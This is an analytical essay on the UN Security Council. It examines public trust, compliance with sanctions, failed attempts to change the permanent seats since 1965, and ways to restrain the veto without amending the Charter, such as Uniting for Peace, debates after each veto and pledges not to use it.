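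Trust also mattered, which fits Hurd's account. Among people who completely trusted the Council's judgement, support for fighting the invader was 45 points higher after unanimous approval than after broad opposition. People with no trust in the Council gave much the same answers whatever it had decided. So if vetoes destroyed that trust, the Council's approval would lose its value. Mikulaschek measured trust at the end of the survey, and respondents who had read about a Russian veto trusted the Council as much as the others did. That is some evidence against the critics, but a single imaginary veto is a weak test of how years of real vetoes over Syria might affect trust.

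The effect of a veto also depends on who casts it. In *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, Matsumura and Tago (2019) ran online survey experiments on vetoes of proposed American military action. A British or French veto lowered support for the action, apparently because people took an ally's objection as a sign that the plan was flawed. They argue that the public learns nothing new from a veto by a state that always says no. Britain and France have not cast a veto since 1989, so most of the vetoes Americans see are expected. As these multiply, a failed resolution may do less to discredit an American war, and the Council would then restrain the United States less, even if its approval kept its value.

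The loss of unanimity may matter more to public opinion than the vetoes. Mikulaschek calculates that the Council adopted 89% of its resolutions unanimously between 1989 and 2014, and by 2024 the share had fallen to 65%. He also examined 463 English-language newspaper articles from the first day of the 2011 air strikes on Libya, and 44% reported that the Council's vote had not been unanimous, although no member had voted against it. But his experiment tested open opposition, and abstentions may worry the public less.

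All this concerns whether Americans support their own country's wars. It says little about whether people elsewhere accept orders from the Council.

### Seats and trust in the UN

Polls of trust in the UN usually ask about the whole organisation, which many people may know better for food aid and refugee camps than for Council votes. A fall in trust after a veto is therefore hard to interpret. Clark and Mikulaschek looked more directly at the Council by comparing countries that joined it as elected members with countries that did not. Public approval of the UN rose by an average of 4 percent while a country served. They also studied news coverage in India before, during and after its 2011–2012 term. Coverage during the term was more positive and less critical of India's lack of influence.

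The gain is modest, and it came from seats that carry no veto. Adding elected seats might therefore win the UN some goodwill in the countries that filled them, even if the permanent members kept all their privileges. We can't tell from this result whether taking the veto away from the permanent members would win more.

*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States what sort of UN they would prefer. It used a conjoint experiment covering nine features of the UN's design. In such experiments, respondents judge invented alternatives that differ in several features at once, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each. Respondents widely supported keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members. They also favoured giving control to bodies that would represent ordinary citizens more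 directly, so wanting different rules for the UN need not mean wanting it to have less power. But their preferences also varied with whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence, so some of the demand for fairness may be national self-interest.

### Do states disobey an unrepresentative Council?

Reformers often warn that states will stop obeying a Council in which they have no say. Widespread refusal would be serious because the Council cannot enforce its decisions on its own, as Binder and Heupel stress in later work on how states defend and attack its legitimacy.

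Some of the plainest breaches of Security Council orders are by permanent members, which can veto any order they dislike. This suggests that exclusion from the Council's decisions is not the main reason states disobey them. The United States voted for sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, but in 1971 Congress passed a law that reopened the American market to Rhodesian chrome, and imports continued until 1977. Russia voted for the arms embargo on North Korea and later fired North Korean missiles at Ukraine. Both governments broke measures they had approved because they wanted the banned goods.

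The reformers' best case is Libya. The Council imposed sanctions on it in 1992 to make it hand over two men suspected of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Hurd's doctoral dissertation, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Power at the United Nations Security Council*, examines how Libya tried to weaken the sanctions by presenting the Council as illegitimate. African governments, which have long sought permanent seats as redress for their exclusion, were receptive. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which then represented almost every African state, announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions that September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments agreed to a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

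In the Libyan case, an attack on the Council's legitimacy helped to produce open, organised defiance that seems to have worked. The reverse veto contributed, because African states could not lift the sanctions while Washington and London opposed it. Yet the threat to defy the sanctions came after they had been in place for six years, and its aim was narrow. The African states wanted the trial held somewhere else and did not reject the Council's authority in general. Libya also had money and friends to support its campaign, to a degree that few targets of sanctions can match.

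Most evasion is less open than this, and disbelief in the Council is only one possible cause. A government may lack the customs officers to inspect cargo, or its officials may profit from letting it through. Researchers could test the effect of representation by comparing how well a country enforces sanctions before, during and after a term as an elected member. If having a say makes states obey, enforcement should improve during the term and decline afterwards. A similar comparison found the 4 percent rise in public approval.

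### Going elsewhere, and coming back

Vetoes have pushed a good deal of the Council's work elsewhere. The chemical weapons inspectors took over assigning blame for chemical attacks in Syria, and after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5. Western governments imposed their own sanctions. None of these measures could bind states such as India and China, which is a drawback of bypassing the Council. Such measures show that the Council had failed to act, but a government may bypass a blocked Council and still accept its right to decide.

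A better test of lost legitimacy is whether states stop asking for the Council's approval when they have other options. For a long time they asked increasingly often. Mikulaschek cites figures showing that the United States had authorisation from an international organisation for 8% of its uses of force during the Cold War and 32% between 1989 and 1998. Some of that rise must have occurred because approval was easier to get once the Soviet Union had stopped opposing American drafts. Failed attempts to get approval are stronger evidence. As Thompson notes in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), the governments that intervened in Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003 tried hard to win the Council's approval and went ahead when they failed. Both times they returned to the Council afterwards for a resolution authorising an international force on the ground.

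The habit of seeking the Council's approval has partly survived the recent run of vetoes. In 2023 Kenya offered to lead a police mission to Haiti. Haiti's government had asked for help, so the mission had a legal basis without the Council, but Kenya wanted a mandate and the Council gave one that October. Two years later the United States took its plan for Gaza to the Council, although it was creating its own Board of Peace to carry out the plan. But in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites without seeking approval first. It justified the attack as self-defence, for which the Charter requires no authorisation. Governments still seem to want the Council's approval when they need other countries' troops or money, and can act without it when they need neither. This fits Voeten's account better than Hurd's, since a state that believed in the Council's right to decide would ask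 even when asking was inconvenient.

States also still compete for elected seats, which is good evidence that the Council still matters. In 1979 Cuba and Colombia went through 154 inconclusive ballots before both gave way to Mexico. Hurd treats such contests as competition for a symbol that has value because states respect the Council. But members also receive more American aid during their terms, especially in years of crisis, and a government could want the money and the access to powerful diplomats even if it thought the veto indefensible. Campaigns for seats are therefore poor evidence that states consider the Council fair.

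A government that wants to deny the Council any recognition can refuse to sit on it. Saudi Arabia did so in October 2013, the day after winning its first seat, in protest at the Council's failures over Syria and the Palestinians. No other state had turned down a seat after winning it. Jordan took its place less than two months later.

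## Why has every attempt since 1965 to change the permanent seats failed?

Almost every government says the Council's permanent membership is out of date. The table compares the five permanent members with the main candidates for new seats, in rounded percentages of the world total. The output figures allow for price differences between countries. The 1950 output figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison and the 2025 ones from the International Monetary Fund. The military figures are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

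| | Output, 1950 | Output, 2025 | Population, 1950 | Population, 2025 | Military spending, 2024 | UN budget, 2025–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 37 | 22 |
| China | 5 | 20 | 22 | 17 | 12 | 20 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 10 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| France | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **All five** | 52 | 42 | 39 | 25 | 59 | 52 |
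| India | 4 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Germany | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Brazil | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Africa | 4 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 2 | 1 |

Comparing military strength in 1945 would mean little, because Germany and Japan had just lost the war and India and most of Africa were under colonial rule. The five permanent members paid about 70% of the UN's first budgets, and the United States alone paid about 40%.

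The five have lost ground since then, but very unevenly. China's share of world output has roughly quadrupled, while Britain's has fallen by two-thirds. On this measure, India's economy is now larger than those of Britain, France and Russia combined, although at market exchange rates it is only about the size of Britain's. Together, the five still account for most of the world's military spending and about half the UN budget. On these figures, the case against some of the permanent members is stronger than the case against the five as a group.

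They also don't point to one list of replacements. Japan and Germany have the best claim by payments to the UN, and India and Africa by population. Africa has 54 countries and more than 1.4 billion people but no permanent seat, as the Ethiopian state news agency ENA points out in *Why Granting UN Security Council Seats Without Veto Power Is Irrelevant* (2026). The founders never set a standard for permanent membership, so each candidate can choose the measure that favors it.

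Elected seats have also become scarcer relative to the UN's membership. Sierra Leone's delegate recalled in a January 2026 meeting, transcribed in United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), that the UN began with 51 members and an eleven-seat Council. There was then one elected seat for every eight states without a permanent one, compared with one for every nineteen now.

### The enlargement of 1965

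The Council has grown only once, after decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership to 113. On 17 December 1963 the General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected seats. China, then represented by the government on Taiwan, was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five later ratified the amendment, which took effect on 31 August 1965.

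The Soviet Union had argued that members could not properly amend the Charter while the Nationalist government, rather than Beijing, held China's seat. Beijing, by then quarrelling openly with Moscow, denied that it had asked for any delay. The Soviet government was therefore obstructing African and Asian states on behalf of a country that did not want it to, and in February 1965 it became the first permanent member to ratify. Any other permanent member that held out would have had to justify itself to new states that both sides in the Cold War were courting.

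States also gave up little by ratifying the amendment, which left the five permanent seats, the veto and the rule for further amendments unchanged. Every region could expect to gain something, and no state saw a neighbour receive a permanent privilege. The episode shows that a permanent member's vote in the Assembly is a poor guide to whether it will ratify.

### Two seats that changed hands

The Charter still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as permanent members. The People's Republic of China has since replaced the government on Taiwan, and Russia has replaced the Soviet Union, both without an amendment.

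After the communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the defeated government retreated to Taiwan and held China's seat for another 22 years. In October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise Beijing's representatives as China's only lawful ones and expel Taiwan's. The United States opposed the expulsion but could not veto it, because the Assembly treated the matter as a question of who represented an existing member. The United States could have vetoed the admission of a new member.

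Russia took over the Soviet seat with even less formality. On 24 December 1991 President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership. The Assembly did not vote, and the Council made no recommendation. The former Ukrainian diplomat Volodymyr Yelchenko complains about this in Voice of America's *Україна знову закликає позбавити Росію права вето в Радбезі ООН*, arguing that Russia should have applied as a new member. At a conference in New York on 1 December 2026, a former American prosecutor described a proposal for Ukraine to claim the seat as a founding member of the UN and one of the Soviet Union's successors.

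The proposal faces a serious difficulty because Ukraine was among the eleven former Soviet republics that endorsed Russia's claim to the seat three days before Yeltsin's letter. Other states have also treated Russia as a permanent member for 35 years, and the International Court of Justice relied on that kind of settled practice when it upheld the rule on abstentions. This route can also only be used to settle who inherits an existing seat, so it can't create one for India or Nigeria.

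### The Razali plan

The Assembly set up a working group on the Council's membership in 1993. In March 1997 its chairman, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed a Council of 24, with four more elected seats and five more permanent ones. The new permanent members would have no veto (*Ấn Độ phản đối đề xuất thành viên thường trực 'hạng hai'*, in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô). Two of the permanent seats were for industrialised states, which was widely taken to mean Germany and Japan. Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean would get one each.

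Razali wanted the Assembly to approve the outline first, choose the states next and amend the Charter last. Italy, Pakistan and other middle-sized states feared that a vote on the outline would commit the UN to new permanent members before anyone knew which states they would be. Many developing countries wanted more time. The United States supported permanent seats for Germany and Japan but said it would not accept a Council of more than about 21 members.

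The plan never came to a vote. In November 1998 the Assembly ruled out Razali's method by adopting resolution 53/30, which requires the support of two-thirds of all UN members for any decision on enlarging the Council. This is stricter than two-thirds of those voting, because abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Opponents of new permanent seats still cited the resolution as part of their mandate in June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

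### The three drafts of 2005

Three groups proposed competing amendments in the summer of 2005, before a summit for the UN's sixtieth anniversary. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four (G4), supported one another's bids for permanent seats. The African Union wanted two permanent seats for Africa. Uniting for Consensus, a group led by Italy and Pakistan that grew out of the opposition to Razali, wanted no new permanent members.

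| Draft | Total seats | New permanent | New elected | Veto for new permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | 25 | 6 | 4 | None before a review after 15 years |
| African Union | 26 | 6 | 5 | The same as the five |
| Uniting for Consensus | 25 | 0 | 10, open to immediate re-election | No new permanent members |

The UN had 191 members, so an amendment needed 128 votes. Without Africa's 53 states and the twelve sponsors of the Uniting for Consensus draft, 126 members remained. The G4 therefore needed at least some African support, because even if all 126, including China and the United States, had voted with it, it would have been two votes short.

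In late July, ministers from the G4 and a group of African governments met in London and outlined a deal in which Africa would stop insisting on an immediate veto and the G4 would accept a 26th seat. African leaders rejected it by a large majority at a summit in Addis Ababa on 4 August. The G4 had already given up the veto for fifteen years in its own draft to make it more acceptable to the five permanent members, so it could hardly agree to Africa's demand for an immediate veto without losing support elsewhere.

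China and the United States meanwhile worked to defeat the G4 draft, which France co-sponsored. China objected above all to a permanent seat for Japan. The United States supported Japan's bid but opposed enlarging the Council by so much. No group put its text to a vote, and all three lapsed.

### Negotiations without a text

In September 2008 the General Assembly agreed (decision 62/557) to begin intergovernmental negotiations, seeking a solution with "the widest possible political acceptance". The talks opened the following year and cover five subjects, known as clusters: the categories of membership, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relations with the Assembly. The United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council* lists a decision to continue the talks at every session since. The latest came on 28 July 2026, when India complained that the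 narrow interests of "a select few" were holding reform hostage, according to IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026).

The talks have never produced a single draft that delegations could amend line by line. A July 2015 document collected their positions, and the two ambassadors who chair the talks regularly revise an "elements paper" on where members agree and disagree. During the 2022–2023 session, governments began presenting complete models of a reformed Council. In *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation*, the Kuwaiti co-chair Tareq AlBanai (2026) calls this a turning point because delegations had until then spoken mostly about principles, but he concedes that members can't yet unite behind one model.

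In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, world leaders promised to reform the Council and to treat Africa as a special case. In a United Nations (2025) paper, the chair of the talks called this the most concrete commitment to reform since the 1960s. But the Pact set no number of seats and no deadline, and it left the veto for further discussion. It did encourage work on a consolidated model that would combine the members' proposals. AlBanai describes this request as a mandate for the co-chairs, but Italy, speaking for Uniting for Consensus in June 2026, warned against treating the Pact as a formal mandate at all.

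### The models of 2026

African leaders approved a detailed model at their summit in February 2026, and the co-chairs sent it to all UN members on 7 April. Under the model, Africa would get at least two permanent seats with a veto, and its elected seats would increase from three to five. The African Union would choose the countries, and the General Assembly would then elect them. In the debate on 20 April, Kenya's delegate said the African position was not an opening bid, according to the UN record.

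The table compares the African Model with its rivals. L.69 is a group of developing countries, many of them small island states.

| Proposal | Total seats | New seats | Veto for the new seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Model | At least 26 | For Africa, 2 permanent and 2 elected | The same as the five, while the veto exists |
| Group of Four | 25 or 26 | 6 permanent, 4 or 5 elected | Not used until a 15-year review decides |
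| L.69 | 27 | 6 permanent, 6 elected | The same as the five, while the veto exists |
| Uniting for Consensus | Up to 27 | Elected only, some with renewable terms of 3 to 5 years | None |
| Co-chairs' fixed regional seats | About 22 | 6 or 7 regional, with long renewable terms | The same as the five |

Under the G4's offer, new permanent members would not use a veto until the review decided the matter. India presented this as a sign of flexibility on 19 May, according to the UN's record of the meeting. But the offer's effect depends heavily on whether the review reaches a decision. If it doesn't, the new members would remain without a veto and the existing five would keep theirs. African governments have reason to distrust such a promise, since the Charter review that smaller states were promised in 1945 never took place.

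The co-chairs offered their own idea as a compromise. Each new seat would belong to a region, and the Assembly would elect a country to fill it for a long term. AlBanai suggests that the country could be re-elected up to twice. Each country elected this way would also have a veto, so the Council could end up with eleven or twelve veto holders, which would make decisions much harder to pass.

The G4 dismissed the idea. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate called it "not a bridge between models" and said the seats were essentially no different from today's elected ones. That description is odd, because the seats would carry a veto. Above all, the G4 seems to want a place that it could never lose in an election. It has good reason to worry about elections, since Germany lost to Austria and Portugal for an ordinary two-year seat in June 2026. CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council*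 notes that both winners had declared their candidacies years before Germany did, so the result is weaker evidence about Germany's standing than it might seem.

African governments also reject longer-term seats as a substitute for permanent ones. China is more receptive. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said in the Assembly's annual debate on 22 October that regional rotating seats were fairer than expanding the two existing categories. He also opposed the early adoption of a consolidated model, negotiations on a text, and "artificial timelines", as Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026) reported.

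Four days later India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, said that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class", according to ETV Bharat's *New UNSC Permanent Members Without Veto Would Be 'Second-Class'* (2026). On the same day Pakistan argued for abolishing or restricting the veto and opposed new permanent members. Its delegate said "the problems cannot be the solution", according to Geo News' *'Institutional paralysis': Pakistan urges abolition or curbs on UNSC veto power* (2026).

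### From 110 supporters to 129 votes

A Charter amendment needs votes from two-thirds of the General Assembly's 193 members, or 129, and then ratification by the same number, including all five permanent members. Any 65 states can block it at either stage just by not voting for it or not ratifying it.

In June 2026 the G4 said that more than 110 states had spoken in favour of new permanent and non-permanent seats during the latest session. It wanted the co-chairs' elements paper to call this a majority instead of "a significant number of delegations". The argument over wording took up much of the meeting, although a simple majority of 97 can't amend the Charter. An amendment needs 129 votes, so if the true figure is close to 110, the G4 is nearly twenty short.

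Its supporters also want different things. Italy pointed out that the African seats would represent a region, while the G4 wants seats for individual countries. It added that some supporters of new permanent seats would not give them the veto. Italy has an interest in making the majority look weak, but the objection is sound. A government can support "both categories" in a speech and still vote against a draft that gives the veto to six more states, or to none.

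African votes matter as much now as they did in 2005. Without Africa's 54 states and the twelve members of Uniting for Consensus, 127 states remain, again two short of the number needed. A plan for new permanent seats cannot succeed without votes from African states or from its declared opponents.

Some reformers hope to bypass the five permanent members by calling a conference to review the whole Charter. The South African scholar Tim Murithi prefers this to the ordinary amendment procedure because the five could not veto the meeting, according to *A Changing World* (2026), a briefing from the Institute for Justice and Reconciliation. But calling the conference would also take 129 votes in the Assembly. That many governments might agree more easily to a meeting than to a list of new permanent members, but they would still have to agree on a list eventually, and the five would still have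 to ratify it.

### What stopped each plan

The General Assembly has not voted on any of the plans made since 1965, so no permanent member has had to refuse ratification. The table shows the obstacle that stopped each plan and, on my best reading of the sources, the next obstacle it would have met.

| Plan | What stopped it | What would probably have come next |
|---|---|---|
| Razali, 1997 | No two-thirds majority for new permanent seats chosen later | American opposition to a Council of 24 |
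| Group of Four, 2005 | The African Union's refusal to drop its demand for a veto | China's refusal to ratify, and perhaps the United States' |
| African Union, 2005 | Too little support outside Africa | The five's opposition to new vetoes |
| Uniting for Consensus, 2005 | Opposition from the G4 and most of Africa | Possibly nothing |
| Models since 2023 | No agreement to negotiate on one text | The two-thirds majority, then ratification by the five |

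The five permanent members' veto over amendments, the most familiar explanation, can't account for these failures by itself. The 2005 drafts would have lacked a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly even if the five had promised to ratify whatever it passed. And in 1963 the other members voted for an enlargement that four of the five did not support, and it took effect.

The amendment veto, like the hidden veto in the Council, influences proposals before any vote. Governments draft their plans with the five in mind, so Razali's plan included no new vetoes and the G4's plan postponed them. The law professor Bharat Desai, writing in Samvada World's *UN Security Council Reform* (2026), thinks the five will not negotiate on either abolishing the veto or sharing it. If he is right, they will block ratification of any plan that satisfies Africa on the veto, but a plan that satisfies them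 will struggle to win Africa's votes.

The five permanent members can also easily appear to favour reform, because none of them has to block it while the other members disagree. The United States supports two permanent African seats without a veto, according to Sierra Leone's The Calabash Newspaper. African governments have said for two decades that they won't accept such seats, so Washington risks little by offering them. In September 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, again supported permanent seats for India and Brazil, but not for their partners Germany and Japan. Russia also insists that reform must not reduce the permanent members' privileges, according to El Balad's *إصلاح الأمم المتحدة يتصدر المناقشة العامة للجمعية العامة*. Neither Donald Trump nor the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, discussed the Council's composition in any detail that month, according to a comparison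 of their speeches in Mail & Guardian's *The UN wants reform* (2026).

Rivalry with the candidates explains which states lead the opposition. Pakistan is India's neighbour and enemy, Italy would become the largest Western European country without a permanent seat if Germany got one, and Argentina and Mexico compete with Brazil for influence in Latin America. South Korea has a similar reason to object to Japan. But the opposing group, Uniting for Consensus, has only twelve members, far short of the 65 states needed to block an amendment. It has kept the question from a vote mainly by insisting on broad agreement first.

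They are right that a new permanent seat would be an entrenched privilege, which its holder could keep for another eighty years after the reasons for granting it had gone. That is now a common complaint about the seats of 1945. Pakistan made a weaker argument in 2023, in a statement quoted in Global Policy Watch's *Pact for the Future* (2024), that a permanent seat reduces the chances of other states in the region to win election. That would be true if the number of Asian seats stayed the same, but the G4 also proposes an additional elected seat for the Asia-Pacific region. India and Japan, which have held elected seats eight and twelve times respectively, would also no longer compete for them.

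The African demand for a veto best explains why the G4's bid failed in 2005, and it could defeat the G4 again. African governments say they want the veto abolished but won't accept permanent seats without it while it exists. This position is consistent, but it asks for the concession the five permanent members are least likely to make. A compromise would also be hard for African leaders to defend, because they don't know whether their own country would get one of the two seats. Most African states would give up a principle and get no permanent seat of their own. The African demand doesn't explain the failure of Razali's plan, however, which met resistance on several sides before it reached a vote.

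India and its partners now mostly blame the negotiating process. India's Parvathaneni said in October that hidden vetoes in the process protect the status quo, according to News India Times' *India Demands Text-Based UNSC Reform at IGN Debates, Rejecting "Piecemeal" Veto Fixes*. Uniting for Consensus holds that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", so a dispute over one of the five clusters of issues can delay the rest. It also wants agreement on every cluster before drafting begins. The Nordic countries replied in June that drafting a consolidated model might be the way to reach agreement. Micronesia has asked for a written record of each meeting and a single text that delegations keep up to date.

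This complaint is fair, but the procedure dates from 2009, so it can't have stopped the plans of 1997 and 2005, which failed even though they had texts. Nor does the procedure prevent a vote now. Any UN member can submit a draft amendment to the Assembly, as the G4 did in 2005, and the G4's foreign ministers said in September 2026 that the Charter doesn't require consensus, according to Milwaukee Sun's *G4 countries call for immediate UNSC reform*. The G4 have not submitted a draft since, which suggests they doubt they have 129 votes. A text would still help, because governments would have to take positions they can now avoid. African states, for example, would have to decide whether a permanent seat with its veto delayed by fifteen years is better than no permanent seat.

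A plan that adds only elected seats, as in 1965, is the most likely to survive ratification. It would leave the permanent members' privileges alone, and Uniting for Consensus says that elected seats are the only expansion on which members broadly agree. Yet News On AIR's *India cautions UNSC reforms fail if expansion limited to only non-permanent category* (2026) reports that India told the negotiators in June 2026 that such a reform would be close to a failure because it would not change the power of the five. The G4 also has a tactical reason to resist. An enlargement would satisfy many of the states that now press for change, and after the last one the permanent seats stayed as they were for sixty years. If Africa also resisted, it and the G4 would have 58 states and could block the amendment with seven more, which they could probably find in L.69.

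## Can the veto be restrained without amending the Charter?

Each permanent member can block any Charter amendment, so other governments have looked for ways to limit the veto without one. Some make a veto more politically damaging to cast, some move the blocked question to another body, and some change the effect of a negative vote.

### Uniting for Peace

The Soviet Union ended its boycott of the Council in August 1950 and could again veto decisions on the Korean war. On 3 November, at American urging, the General Assembly responded by adopting resolution 377 (V), known as Uniting for Peace. Under the resolution, the Assembly takes up a matter at once if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from doing its job. It can then recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

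Nine Council members can refer a question to the Assembly, and no permanent member can veto the referral because it is procedural. A majority in the Assembly can also call an emergency special session, but the Assembly's recommendations need two-thirds of the members present and voting. The Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five, according to Security Council Report.

In a 1962 opinion on UN expenses, the International Court of Justice held that only the Council can order coercive action. But it also held that the Assembly may set up a peacekeeping force if the states concerned consent, and may charge all members for it. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay for forces they opposed.

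The Assembly has used the procedure to recommend force only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the UN's action in Korea after China had entered the war. Lawyers still disagree about whether this added anything, since the Council had recommended military help the summer before and the troops were already fighting.

Suez is the best example of the Uniting for Peace procedure working. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a secret agreement with Britain and France. Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions calling for an Israeli withdrawal, then attacked Egypt. The Council referred the crisis to the General Assembly by seven votes to two, with the United States and the Soviet Union in favour. Within a week the Assembly had called for a ceasefire and created the UN Emergency Force, the first armed peacekeeping force. British and French troops left in December,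 and Israel withdrew the following March.

The Assembly's votes gave Britain and France a respectable way out, but American pressure was much of the reason they withdrew. The United States refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to leave. In the same days the Soviet Union sent its army to crush an uprising in Hungary and vetoed a draft resolution telling it to stop. The Council used the same procedure to send the matter to the Assembly, which called for a Soviet withdrawal by 50 votes to 8. The Soviet Union ignored the call, and nobody was ready to pressure it as heavily as the United States had pressured Britain.

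The force in Egypt also depended on Egypt's consent. When Egypt withdrew that consent in May 1967, the peacekeepers left, and war broke out less than three weeks later.

In February 2022 the Council referred the invasion of Ukraine to the Assembly over Russia's negative vote, its first such referral since 1982. The Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw, with no visible effect on the fighting. It achieved more where it could act itself or where others were willing to carry out its recommendations. In April 2022 it suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, whose members it elects. That November it recommended a register of the damage done to Ukraine, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, set one up six months later.

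Support has since shrunk. A resolution on a lasting peace in Ukraine passed in February 2026 with 107 votes in favour, 12 against and 51 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian news site iPress. A March 2022 resolution received 141 votes in favour, but the two texts differed, so the comparison is rough.

The Assembly now meets all year and discusses disputes that the Council is also handling, so it often doesn't need Uniting for Peace. It didn't use the procedure in December 2016, when it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria. The body can't try anyone, but it can give prosecutors evidence for cases in national courts.

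Gaston (2026) argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could and should use this freedom to preserve monitoring and other functions on its own authority in Western Sahara, where the UN mission began shutting down after Russia's veto in October 2026. The Suez force is a precedent, but like that force, a new mission would need the consent of the parties on the ground and money from the UN's members.

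### A debate after every veto

Liechtenstein led a campaign for a more modest measure, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 April 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (resolution 76/262, 2022) requires its president to call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already discussing the same situation in an emergency special session. The state that cast the veto may speak first but doesn't have to explain itself. When Security Council Report reviewed the debates in March 2026, every state that had cast a veto had chosen to speak.

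Britain, France and the United States were among the 83 co-sponsors. Britain and France had little to lose, because they had not cast a veto since 1989. The United States also had little to lose, because many of its vetoes concerned Israel and the Palestinians, on which the Assembly already had an open emergency session. All three could expect the debates to embarrass Russia, which had invaded Ukraine two months earlier.

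United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024), a table updated in August 2026, lists 20 occasions on which permanent members had used the veto since the resolution. Fourteen led to a debate, and the Assembly took up the other six in emergency sessions. The vetoes over Iran and Western Sahara that autumn brought the number of debates to 16 by mid-November. In late October, according to Geo News, the Assembly's president counted 21 meetings. He may have added the six emergency sessions to the 15 debates held by then.

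Vetoes did not become rarer. The next table uses the veto lists for the years since 2011. Its last column leaves out drafts on Israel and the Palestinians, because the war in Gaza could account for the increase.

| Period | Proposals vetoed | Per year | Per year, without Israel and the Palestinians |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 to 25 April 2022 | 27 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 26 April 2022 to early December 2026 | 23 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

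The rate doubled, and even without the Middle Eastern drafts it rose by about a third. The debates may still have had an effect, because relations among the five were also getting worse and there might otherwise have been even more vetoes. To show a deterrent effect, a researcher would need a case in which a permanent member let a draft pass to avoid a debate. Denmark came closest to claiming one when it suggested that pressure from the elected members had helped restore cross-border aid to Syria in July 2022. But the Council renewed the aid on 12 July, nine days before the Assembly debated Russia's veto.

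The debates may even encourage some vetoes, because a government that forces a rival to veto a draft in public now gets a second meeting about the veto. Russia has complained that vetoes often come from such tactical contests. Its delegate Dmitry Polyanskiy also dismissed resolution 76/262 as self-promotion by its author, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Debates Security Council’s Rising Veto Use*.

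The states that cast vetoes don't seem to find the debates very uncomfortable either. In April 2026, after the veto on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, Russia told the Assembly that the draft would have been a "carte blanche" for further attacks on Iran, and the United States accused Russia and China of protecting a sponsor of terrorism (News' *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure after China, Russia veto* (2026)). Both sides had already made their case in the Council nine days earlier.

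None of the 14 debates listed by United Nations University led to a resolution. In September 2025 the Assembly asked its president to include recommendations for action in the summaries of these debates. allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto* still described the summary planned for the Western Sahara debate as purely factual. The main benefit so far is a public record of why members cast each veto and which governments objected.

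### Promises not to use the veto

French officials began working on voluntary limits in 1999, after NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's approval. In 2001 an international commission sponsored by Canada proposed that permanent members should not veto military action to protect civilians if a majority supported it and their "vital state interests" were not involved. That exception would have let each permanent member decide when the limit applied. World leaders left even this limited proposal out of their 2005 declaration on protecting people from atrocities, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

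Governments have since put forward two pledges, both in 2015. Security Council Report gives the number of supporters in March 2026.

| | French and Mexican declaration | Code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The five permanent members, if all agree | Any state that sits on the Council |
| What they promise | Not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity | Not to vote against a credible draft to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes |
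| Supporters | 107 states | 130 states and two observers |
| Permanent members among them | France | France and Britain |

Britain made its support conditional on the word "credible", which leaves each signatory to judge whether a draft is a serious attempt to stop an atrocity or a political manoeuvre. Neither pledge has an independent body to decide when an atrocity is taking place. France has suggested that the Secretary-General could decide, on his own initiative or at the request of either the UN's human rights chief or fifty states from different regions.

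The pledges have had no measurable effect on vetoes. France and Britain had already stopped using the veto, and Russia, China and the United States, which vetoed drafts on Syria, Ukraine and Gaza, have signed neither pledge. The code could still matter for elected members, because their votes can help a draft reach the nine it needs to pass. A permanent member that wanted to block the draft would then have to veto it openly, when it might otherwise have relied on other members not to support it.

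Some lawyers argue that vetoing action against genocide already breaks international law, so states don't need to promise not to do it. In September 2025 Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, urged the Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether such vetoes are lawful. Sceptics reply that governments worded the 2005 declaration carefully to avoid placing any legal duty on the Council to stop atrocities. If the court found these vetoes unlawful, other states might feel free to disregard them, but an advisory opinion would not bind the permanent member that cast the veto.

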